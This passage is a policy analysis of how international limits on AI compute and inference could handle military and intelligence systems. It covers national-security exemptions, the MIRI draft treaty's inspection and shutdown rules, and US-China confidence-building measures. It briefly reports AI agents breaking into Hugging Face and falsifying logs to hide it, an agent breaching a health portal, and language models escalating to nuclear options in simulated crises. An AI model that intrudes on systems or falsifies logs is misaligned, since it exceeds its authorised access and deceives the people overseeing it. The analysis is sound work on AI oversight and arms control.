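An exemption needs a clear boundary, and the European laws do not draw one. ECNL (2022), a civil society group, complained that neither the draft AI Act nor the treaty provisions it referred to defined "military purposes". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the convention's "blanket exemption" for national security, which applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

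The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that national security means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). A threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general, permanent risk of disorder. That distinction is hard to apply when a company first puts an AI system on the market, because nobody knows yet what threats the system will be used to counter. The member states have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that some will use the AI Act's exemption for work such as border control.

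The EU has a court that can overrule a government. The court has also held that the exception covers only purely governmental activity, so the Act's wording on private firms may conflict with the court's case law. China and the United States have no such court above them, so under an inference limit with a similar exemption, each would in practice decide for itself which of its systems counted as national security.

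An exemption for military and intelligence systems could let governments relabel civilian chips. Suppose a limit capped civilian chips, and a government wanted more inference than the cap allowed. It could sign a contract with a cloud company, classify one of the company's data centres and remove the chips there from its civilian total. The company could then run models that design new chips or write software for other AI systems, and the government could call the work strategic. Inspectors would know that the chips had left the civilian list but could not ask what they were being used for. Unlike hiding chips, this might not break the treaty.

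A machine can become classified without any change to its hardware, as the Venado supercomputer did when Los Alamos National Laboratory moved it to a classified network. Nothing suggests that the laboratory did this to avoid a rule, but a government could do the same for that purpose.

The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's exemption can guard against relabelling only if someone can check a system for other uses, and an exempt site is closed to outsiders. Verfassungsblog explains that a system serving both an intelligence agency and the ordinary police must comply with the Act. The Act's wording also leaves room for argument. The preamble, in a copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, puts a system sold for civilian purposes outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes a narrower exemption, for systems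 "exclusively designed" for such purposes. Commercial language models were designed for the public, so under the Commission's description the exemption would not cover a copy on a military network.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument raises another problem for supporters of an exemption. If military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, a rule that treats them differently is hard to enforce. An exemption would require someone to sort military chips from civilian ones, which a cap on all of a country's chips would avoid. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that between the world wars, the great powers could have checked a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on military ones, but that a total ban would have meant giving up civilian vehicles as well.

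Supporters could reply that the exemption should depend on a physical feature instead of a purpose. A treaty might exempt only chips on air-gapped networks, which cannot serve the public over the internet. A company that relabelled its data centre to qualify would lose its ordinary customers, so companies would have less reason to relabel chatbot services. The rule would do less to stop a company from using AI for its own research, which needs no customers and might be the most valuable use under a tight cap.

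They could also propose a ceiling on exempt chips. That would limit relabelling, but the other parties would want to count the chips, so the state would again have to open its secret sites.

### Whether other states would accept a civilian limit

A civilian limit would constrain a country more if private companies owned most of its chips than if the government owned them or could easily take control of them. Secretive states would also have an advantage. The Pentagon has named the companies on its classified networks, while outsiders know little about what the Chinese military runs. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War partly because it believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union.

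Whether a state would sign depends on what it fears. If it worries mainly about a rival's use of AI in war, a civilian limit offers it very little and may lead the rival to move computing power to its military. If it worries more about companies running increasingly powerful systems without adequate safeguards, or renting them to criminals, it could gain from a civilian limit without knowing anything about military networks.

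Supporters of an exemption can also point to other ways of restraining armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour where they cannot verify limits on capabilities. According to VOA, the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, and VOA does not mention any way of checking it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that when a state breaks rules on behaviour, others can respond only after the damage is done.

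The last reply is that a limited agreement may be better than none. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but did not limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. They also defend the nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that a deal with full access might have been impossible and that partial access might have been enough.

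The Iranian comparison only partly supports the case for an exemption. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors who watch the plants that make these materials can detect a weapons programme without entering a military base. But a military that already has its chips and model weights can run inference without using any civilian site. The closest equivalent to a centrifuge plant is the chip factory. A civilian limit would restrain a military programme only if monitors could follow new chips from the factory and notice when large numbers went to exempt sites.

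## The case for covering military systems under special inspection rules

Monitors who followed new chips from the factory to an exempt military site would know how many chips went in, but not how they were used. Some supporters of international limits think this gap would ruin an agreement, because each side would expect the other to exploit the exemption. They want the limits to cover military and intelligence systems, with inspections adapted to protect secrets.

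In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published what is probably the most detailed treaty text of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that if anyone built it, every country would be in danger, so one uninspected site could defeat the whole agreement.

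They also explain why states could not be left to choose which chips to declare. Even governments that took part willingly would not trust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. With a military exemption, each would know that the other had chips it could not inspect, and would have to guess how many there were and what they were being used for. A cautious defence ministry would guess high and move more of its own chips behind the exemption.

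This argument is more persuasive for superintelligence than for a limit on inference. If the aim is to slow an arms race, a small amount of unmonitored inference may do little harm, and a treaty might survive a few exempt sites.

### What a military site would declare

Article V of the MIRI draft requires each state to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility it has declared to an international technical body. The article makes no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. A set of chips counts as a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents and the chips either share a site, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but a modest military computing room could easily exceed the threshold.

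States would have 120 days to compile a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and would have to update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within the country, and wait for the technical body's approval. In an emergency they could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable, which would matter to an army at war. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone destroyed them under supervision. The draft does not explain how a state would account for chips lost in combat.

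The register would also show each country's intelligence services the location of every military cluster the other declares. Article X requires the technical body to give everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered, because Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions. Inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, which protects secrets they see on a visit but not facts the state has to declare. Article X is almost the opposite of Daley's idea, which was to remove secrets before a rival saw any of the data.

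### Lighter inspections and the off switch

Article VII requires states to accept continuous on-site checks on how declared chips are used. The technical body would choose the methods, which range from resident inspectors and cameras to power measurements. Paragraph 5 lets it treat sites differently depending on how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Sensitive sites "might" have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter, a wording that leaves nearly all of this to later negotiation.

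In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some military and intelligence data centres may exceed the threshold while doing work unrelated to AI. They argue that someone would still have to verify that the work is unrelated, and that the United States and China would work with the agencies, through the technical body, to get the necessary information while protecting secrets.

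They also warn that different rules for different sites could make the agreement less viable if states saw them as unfair. They do not develop the point, but the complaint could easily arise, because a country with a large classified programme would have more sites under the lighter rules than one that relied on commercial clouds. Governments would also have a reason to label as many sites as possible sensitive. An exemption creates the same incentive, but the problem is milder here because a relabelled site would stay on the register and still face some checks.

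More immediately, the automated checks are not ready. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against a capable state that fears being caught, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Until the technology matures, they expect verification would require either permanent on-site monitoring or switching the chips off.

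Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the other side of this trade-off, in which physical access can often make up for immature technology. A secret military site would offer the least access, so it would need the most mature technology. So for its first few years, paragraph 5 would offer armed forces a concession that the technical body could not safely grant.

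Paragraph 3 contains the fallback. If the technical body cannot be confident that chips are not doing prohibited work, the state must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they stay off. This prevents a stalemate, because a military that protects its secrets by refusing adequate checks must shut down its chips.

Proving that a chip is off is also much easier than proving that it is doing something harmless. Scher and Thiergart judge that a check on a shutdown would be feasible within a year, using the site's power draw, knowledge of its backup generators and perhaps thermal images. None of these exposes a prompt or a document. But they suggest shutdowns for emergencies and transitions, because turning off useful systems is expensive, and for a military the order could come at a bad time. A shutdown during the war with Iran would have deprived American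 forces of Claude.

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection also needs the agreement of both. As written, either country could apparently block a shutdown or an inspection at its own military sites, while states outside the council could not. Doing so would be risky, because Article XII authorises sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against suspected superintelligence projects. These two countries probably matter most, and their compliance at secret sites would depend heavily on fear of retaliation.

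### A limit on training, not on inference

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of older models above 10^23, and it requires approval for any training run above 10^22. It does not cap inference, so a military that already had ChatGPT or DeepSeek on a classified network could keep using it for intelligence analysis, or to help choose targets, as much as its declared chips allowed.

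The draft would, however, affect the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so adjusting all the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. The Pentagon would need approval for a run of more than about 17 billion tokens, and could not legally train on more than about 170 billion. To get approval, it would have to give the technical body supervised access to the training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. The draft includes safeguards for classified data, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to show intelligence reports to Chinese inspectors on any terms. It would probably keep its runs below the approval threshold instead.

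Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing something dangerous. They say it is unclear how hard inference is to monitor, but warn that it will get harder as models improve and might become impossible. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to do much towards creating superintelligence, but models have improved since then, so this judgement is less reassuring now. They believe a treaty would have to control inference too, and by more invasive means, if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI research.

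Under the draft, a military site has to show that it is not training a large model. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could install slow cables between groups of chips and check that they stayed in place without learning which model was running or what anyone asked it. Slow cables would prove very little under an inference limit because they still allow inference. The site would have to reveal how much inference it did, or for what purpose, which the draft mostly avoids requiring.

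The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is also based on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take two years to reach the 10^24 operations at which the ban begins. A state that wanted to cheat on training would gain little from so small a cluster. For inference, however, the same chips would be useful immediately, since at a tenth of their peak speed they could process nearly 700 million tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model. Many such clusters in separate buildings could do the inference work of one large data centre. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid declaring them, but inspectors would still have to find the pieces, and small clusters are the hardest to detect.

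Monitoring the models could not replace monitoring the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring inference requires knowledge of every running copy of a model. They find it promising to secure the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that the number of data centres would have to be small. This might work for a model that one company keeps on its own servers. But it is too late to contain DeepSeek's open models, which any army can download, and couriers have already carried OpenAI's weights into Los Alamos.

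A cap on chips could draw on the draft more than any other form of inference limit, because Article V already provides for counting chips.

### Moving the chips away from the secrets

Scher and Thiergart list measures that could make inspections easier, including a rule against placing AI data centres next to sensitive military facilities. An inspector who visits a data centre inside a naval base also sees the base, while one who visits a stand-alone data centre sees only racks, cables and cooling equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the rule would let a state safely accept more monitoring.

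Under a related rule in the MIRI draft, states try to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers in declared facilities. Keeping them separate makes it easier to check what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart also argue for separation because cutting the power to a mixed site would stop important systems that have nothing to do with AI.

Separate sites can be practical for classified work, because analysts on an air-gapped network do not have to work in the same building as the chips. A government could put the chips in an ordinary industrial building and keep its analysts, antennas and weapons elsewhere. Commercial cloud companies that set aside data centres for classified customers may already be doing something similar. Venado is close to the worst case because it is inside a nuclear weapons laboratory.

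But some systems exist to process secrets, and those secrets travel to the new building over the network. How much this matters depends on what the treaty limits:

- Under a cap on chips, it matters fairly little, because inspectors only count the hardware.
- Under a budget of computation or tokens, the meter would show when the site was busy, wherever it stood.
- Under a ban on certain uses, moving the building would barely help, because inspectors would still need evidence from inside the system.

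In every case, foreign inspectors would be standing near machines that hold secrets and might tamper with them.

Separation also has military drawbacks. A standalone site whose address a rival knows is easier to attack than a room on a large base, and its links to headquarters would also need defending. Ships and forward units need some computing power on the spot. The rule would be cheapest for data centres not yet built, so a treaty could apply it to new sites first. Existing sites would then remain a problem for years.

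### Monitoring military AI alone

One proposal would reverse the usual exemption by monitoring military AI and leaving civilian AI alone. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that general limits on computing power are contentious because they may harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. They suggest that limits on military systems only "may offer a more viable pathway". Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but do not speak for it.

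They hypothesize that the amount of computation is more closely related to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. Their proposal depends on this hypothesis, which they have not tested. They call for experiments on how computation affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the experiments showed a strong relationship, participating countries could build tamper-resistant systems to monitor the computing power used for military AI, and use them to enforce limits under a treaty. The idea that a military-only scheme would be politically easier is also a conjecture, and a surprising one, since armed forces guard their secrets more closely than most companies do.

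The experiments that Fujimoto and Benz describe are evidence of danger, but they compared models and did not measure whether risk rises with the amount of computation. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them, in rare cases, chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues later found similar behaviour in 12 newer models and reported that better reasoning did not remove it. Risk may not rise reliably with computation, because a small model on a drone could pick targets using very little of it, while a large cluster might only plan deliveries of spare parts.

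The proposal would also need a boundary between military and civilian computing, just as an exemption would. A government could move military work to a civilian cloud that nobody monitored. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI by who develops, operates or uses it, so the treaty would formally cover that work, but monitors would have to look inside the civilian cloud to find it. Their examples are armed forces, and it is not clear whether a civilian intelligence agency such as the CIA would count. They also write about monitoring the development of military AI, so their scheme would need to be extended to limit inference.

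### What a general staff would be asked to accept

One objection to all of these plans is that no general staff would agree to them. Fujimoto and Benz nearly concede this. They write that, at present, getting every advanced military power to open up its AI systems voluntarily looks like "an insurmountable hurdle", and they cite the February 2026 expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads.

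The MIRI draft gives generals more reasons to refuse. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in fewer places, partly because this makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. The same treaty would have states disclose the location of every large cluster, and it authorises strikes on AI hardware in some circumstances. It also allows devices that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely. The United States and China could each veto such an order, but neither could rule out the other hacking the devices.

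Supporters can reply that each side would have to open its sites but would also see the other's. To protect both, the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country and requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors. This may be a good bargain for a general who fears a rival's secret programme more than exposure.

Even when inspections are reciprocal, a country reveals more if it has more classified AI or relies more on secrecy. Inspecting a rival's sites also doesn't make a country's own sites safer from attack.

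Scher and colleagues rely more on leaders' fear. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop AI development, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk of extinction. Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows why this fear could help: a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain less from cheating. With the invented figures used earlier, if cheating succeeded one time in ten, a fall in the gain from 50 to 20 would make the government comply even if monitors caught no failed attempts. Inspections of secret sites could then be much lighter.

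The same reasoning works badly for a limit on inference. A general who runs more inference than the treaty allows may get better intelligence without believing that this will cause human extinction. Monitoring therefore has to stay strict, because there is still much to gain from cheating.

Supporters also propose starting with easier steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration against certain uses of AI and some limited reports on chips. Yearly confidential reports on "high-consequence AI systems" would come next, covering each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it uses, and the locations and capacities of data centres. Tests of the inspection methods and negotiations on binding limits would follow, and the treaty would come last.

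Reporting on high-consequence systems postpones the military question for less time than it seems to, because an honest report would include the most important military systems. Their purposes and capabilities are more sensitive than a count of chips. A government could define "high-consequence" to exclude them, but its rival would then learn nothing about the systems that worried it most.

The draft's schedule for registering chips has a similar weakness, because it is based on size. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, within ten days for those above 1,000 and within a hundred days for those above 100, while the rest could take two years. Venado is large enough to be monitored within the first ten days. Military leaders would probably prefer a schedule that began with commercial data centres and reached classified ones last. But Scher and colleagues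 warn that any staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips, and starting with commercial sites would leave military ones unmonitored for longest.

Trial inspections might be an easier start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. These restrictions are meant to protect companies' trade secrets, but they would also limit what inspectors saw at a military site. The paper also considers an agency of American allies, without China, more likely than a global one. Allies could use such an agency to practise inspections on each other's less sensitive sites, though neither the United States nor China would learn anything about the other's military systems.

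## The case for confidence-building measures in place of limits

The United States and China could share some information about their military AI without capping it or admitting inspectors. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty without limiting what either side builds. They include accident notices, hotlines, data exchanges and promises about conduct.

War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence policy magazine, published a detailed case for confidence-building measures after the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The article argues that great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired, and that they would hesitate to accept any constraint on AI while its military value is so uncertain. But neither the United States nor China wants an accidental war, and that shared interest may be enough for a more modest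 arrangement.

### How these measures work without verification

The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Neither side could check that the other's messages were true, but the messages were still useful because each government sometimes wanted the other to know the truth.

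A cap gives a state a reason to hide whatever exceeds it. But after an accident, a state usually wants its rival to believe it was unintended, because the rival may otherwise retaliate. Some governments would lie, but a message can still be informative if liars send it less often than honest governments do.

Suppose a Chinese power network fails. Officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that the United States attacked it and a 70% chance that an American AI agent caused the failure by accident. They also believe that Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents, and would send a false one after 40% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the probability of an attack becomes

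0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

If no notice arrives, the probability rises to 72%. The figures are invented, but they show why an unverified notice can calm a crisis and why having a channel can make silence more alarming. If Washington sent notices as often after attacks as after accidents, Beijing would learn nothing from them.

Regular exchanges can also establish what behaviour is normal. European states, Russia and the United States exchange information about their armed forces under the Vienna Document, last revised in 2011. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain unusual troop movements near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded that month. Its silence was a warning, though satellite images had already shown the troops. Outsiders cannot photograph classified AI as they can a tank column, so a refusal to answer questions about it would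 be harder to interpret.

As War on the Rocks acknowledges, confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing its Vienna Document data.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the leaders' meeting. The statement covers one decision, which probably no leader wanted to hand to a machine, and neither government offered a way to check compliance.

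The talks resumed under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent negotiated with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* quotes Bessent as wanting "an incident line" for constant communication. Bessent expected that the two sides would next define protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups.

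Trump ruled out anything stronger than confidence-building measures. On the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two items. The ministry separately said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That sentence did not mention AI, but a military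 line may matter more for classified systems than a civilian one.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice at their next meeting, both in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He still spoke of the alert channel as one the two governments had agreed to establish, so it was probably not yet working.

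Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes". He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (both quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An AI system that picks one target in a long campaign might break the first version but not the second.

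VOA pointed out that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which supports Bessent's account a little (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). It seems likely that the leaders discussed human control and agreed in general terms, but it is much less certain that Xi accepted either of Bessent's versions.

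### Incident notices

In an incident notice, a government would tell a rival that an AI system had malfunctioned or acted without permission, and what damage it might cause. The government could also use the notice to explain an action that the rival might mistake for an attack, a use described in Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Neither the US nor China has published a list of events that would trigger a notice. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the contents of the notices were also unclear.

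VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects suggestions about which incidents such a channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. In recent examples, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson suggests alerting both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

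Most of these examples involve commercial AI. An agent on an air-gapped network cannot reach foreign websites, so classified inference would rarely set off Triolo's trigger. The main exception is a system for cyber operations, which has to access foreign networks. A government would be especially reluctant to explain that system's mistakes.

Classified AI could also cause a crisis by misinforming the people who use it. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because an AI system had produced a false intelligence report. Calling the other side might expose such an error, but the caller would have to reveal what its analysts believed and perhaps their sources. Commanders might prefer to check the report themselves, even if that took longer.

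Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. But if a system fails on a classified network, the company and the regulator may not know about it. Anthropic, for instance, cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. The agency that ran the system would have to admit the failure to its own government before anyone could decide whether to notify a rival.

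Even a truthful notice would reveal little about the military's wider use of AI. The recipient might learn that one model had produced a false warning at one command, but not how many copies the military ran or how often they worked properly. A year without notices could mean that the military had no accidents, used AI very little, or had accidents and did not report them.

A government could abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. It could also blame a company's product for something a military system did, or send a false alarm to see how its rival reacted. The recipient could check a notice against its own network logs, which would show what an intruder did but often not whether anyone ordered it. Repeated lies would presumably make the channel useless, so a government would have some reason to save a lie for an important occasion, when the recipient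 would most need the truth.

### Pledges about conduct

A pledge is a government's claim to a rival about what it will not do. The Biden-Xi statement and the Shenzhen understanding are both examples. More than 50 countries have also endorsed a wider pledge, a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China was not among them.

Pledges are attractive for secret systems because they need very little disclosure. A government can promise that a person will approve every major attack without revealing which model recommends targets, where it runs or how much inference it does. Pledges can also influence a government's own forces. If a president has told a rival that humans will stay involved, officers and lawyers can cite the promise when someone proposes removing humans from the process. A written promise would be easier to cite.

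The Shenzhen pledge's requirements are less clear. Washington has not explained what counts as enough human involvement, which leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike (volny.centrum.cz). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The two readings would allow very different systems. Under the looser reading, an officer might approve a plan in the morning and leave an AI system to choose hundreds of targets by evening. Under the stricter reading, an officer who had to confirm 100 strikes in an hour would have 36 seconds for each. It is not obvious in either case that the officer makes the decision.

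Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies. A commander could therefore gradually stop following the pledge without deciding to break it.

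A government could easily fake compliance by adding an approval button, recording that an officer pressed it and showing the record to anyone who asked. Proving that the officer had understood the recommendation and could have refused it would be much harder. Rivals would probably learn of a broken pledge only from a leak, a captured machine or an attack that no human seemed to have ordered.

Preparations for autonomous warfare are continuing alongside the pledge. Frudd reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. This is consistent with Bessent's account, since humans could still approve the command's major operations. But Chinese planners can see the command being set up, while the promise about how it will behave rests on a television interview.

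### Voluntary data returns

Governments could also fill in a yearly form about their military AI. It might cover spending, the number of staff with access, the general purposes of the systems and the rules for using them. A more ambitious form could include the total number of chips. The usage figures that Hegseth ordered his AI office to collect could supply some of the answers.

Neither of the two long-running precedents has a very good record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, including on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and past weapons work. For the first 25 years, fewer than half of the members filed a return in any year. Participation has since risen to roughly half. A state that files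 nothing faces no penalty, and each government decides whether the public may read its return.

The Soviet Union took part from 1987, the first year of the exchange, but its returns did not mention its enormous secret biological weapons programme, and the forms gave other governments no way to detect the lie. Russia acknowledged part of the programme in its 1992 return, after a defector had described it to British intelligence.

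An American case is closer to classified AI. In 2001 the New York Times reported that the United States had carried out secret biodefence projects. In one, a team built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government had left these projects out of its returns. It considered the work defensive and legal, so it may not have seen the omission as cheating. An intelligence agency could make the same argument about a secret AI system.

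The information in the UN's military expenditure reports is less sensitive. In 1980 the General Assembly set up a standard form on which states report their spending each year, broken down by categories such as personnel, procurement and research. About 80 states reported at the peak in the early 2000s, but in some later years fewer than 50 did, or about a quarter of the UN's members.

Secretive governments sometimes join such exchanges. China began reporting its military spending in 2007, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks military budgets, has long estimated that spending to be well above the official figure. The gap could exist without false entries, because a government can pay for military work through a budget that it doesn't count as military. A similar report on AI would have the same weakness. If a defence ministry rents chips from a cloud company,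 the cost may appear under general computing services, and an intelligence agency's spending may not appear at all.

Voluntary returns therefore reveal most about states with little to hide. They can still be useful, because a return gives other governments something specific to ask about, and a false one, if exposed, can embarrass the government that filed it. A blank return shows which government declined to answer. Neither record gives much reason to expect a government to report its most secret AI systems voluntarily, or its rivals to believe the figures if it did.

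### Domestic oversight

A government that will not admit foreign inspectors can still have its own cleared officials examine its classified systems. Legislators could receive secret reports, and agencies could publish lists of what they use AI for. Other countries would learn what the rules were and that someone had the power to check compliance, but they would not normally see the results of those checks.

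The United States set up a system of this kind in October 2024, when Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI and the White House published a framework to go with it. The framework applied to the military and intelligence agencies. It:

- banned some uses outright, such as removing the human from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons;
- required agencies to test "high-impact" systems, assess their risks, monitor them and train the people who used them;
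- required each agency to list its high-impact uses every year and send the list to the president's national security adviser;
- let an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum safeguards, for example if they would seriously obstruct critical operations.

The yearly list would have been the most useful part for an inference limit, but it recorded uses rather than chips or tokens. It went to the White House, so a foreign government could read the rules without learning how many systems they covered.

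The framework's standing became doubtful within three months. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, and three days later he ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's order. Neither of these orders withdrew the framework by name. It is unclear whether agencies still compile the lists. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, with its 30-day deployment target and "any lawful use" contracts, indicates that the Pentagon now values speed over the caution the framework called for.

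Congress has other means of oversight. Its defence authorisation act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November, according to Frudd. Unlike foreign governments, legislators can demand classified details and withhold money, but they depend on agencies to tell them which programmes exist.

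Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and listed more than 1,700 for 2024, but the military and the intelligence agencies are exempt from publishing theirs. A public inventory of classified systems would have to be vague, with entries such as "translation" or "image analysis", and it could omit any programme whose existence was secret. The public has so far learned more about how the Pentagon tests a classified model from Anthropic's lawsuit than from any inventory.

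An agency could defeat domestic oversight by defining "high-impact" narrowly, granting itself waivers or classifying a programme at a level its inspectors are not cleared for. A president can also replace the inspectors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

American oversight might reassure Beijing slightly, because courts, journalists and opposition politicians sometimes expose what an administration would rather hide. Chinese oversight would probably reassure Washington less, because the People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party and China has no independent legislature or press that could contradict the official account. If the two countries relied on domestic oversight, the United States would again reveal more than it learned.

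### Whether these measures could lead to a limit

The main criticism of all four measures is that none restricts the amount of inference. The Pentagon could report every accident, keep a person involved in every strike, file an accurate return and show Congress everything, while increasing its classified inference a hundredfold. China could do the same. That may be acceptable to people who worry about a few dangerous mistakes, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the danger grows with the quantity of inference, or who fears that a rival's classified systems will speed up AI research.

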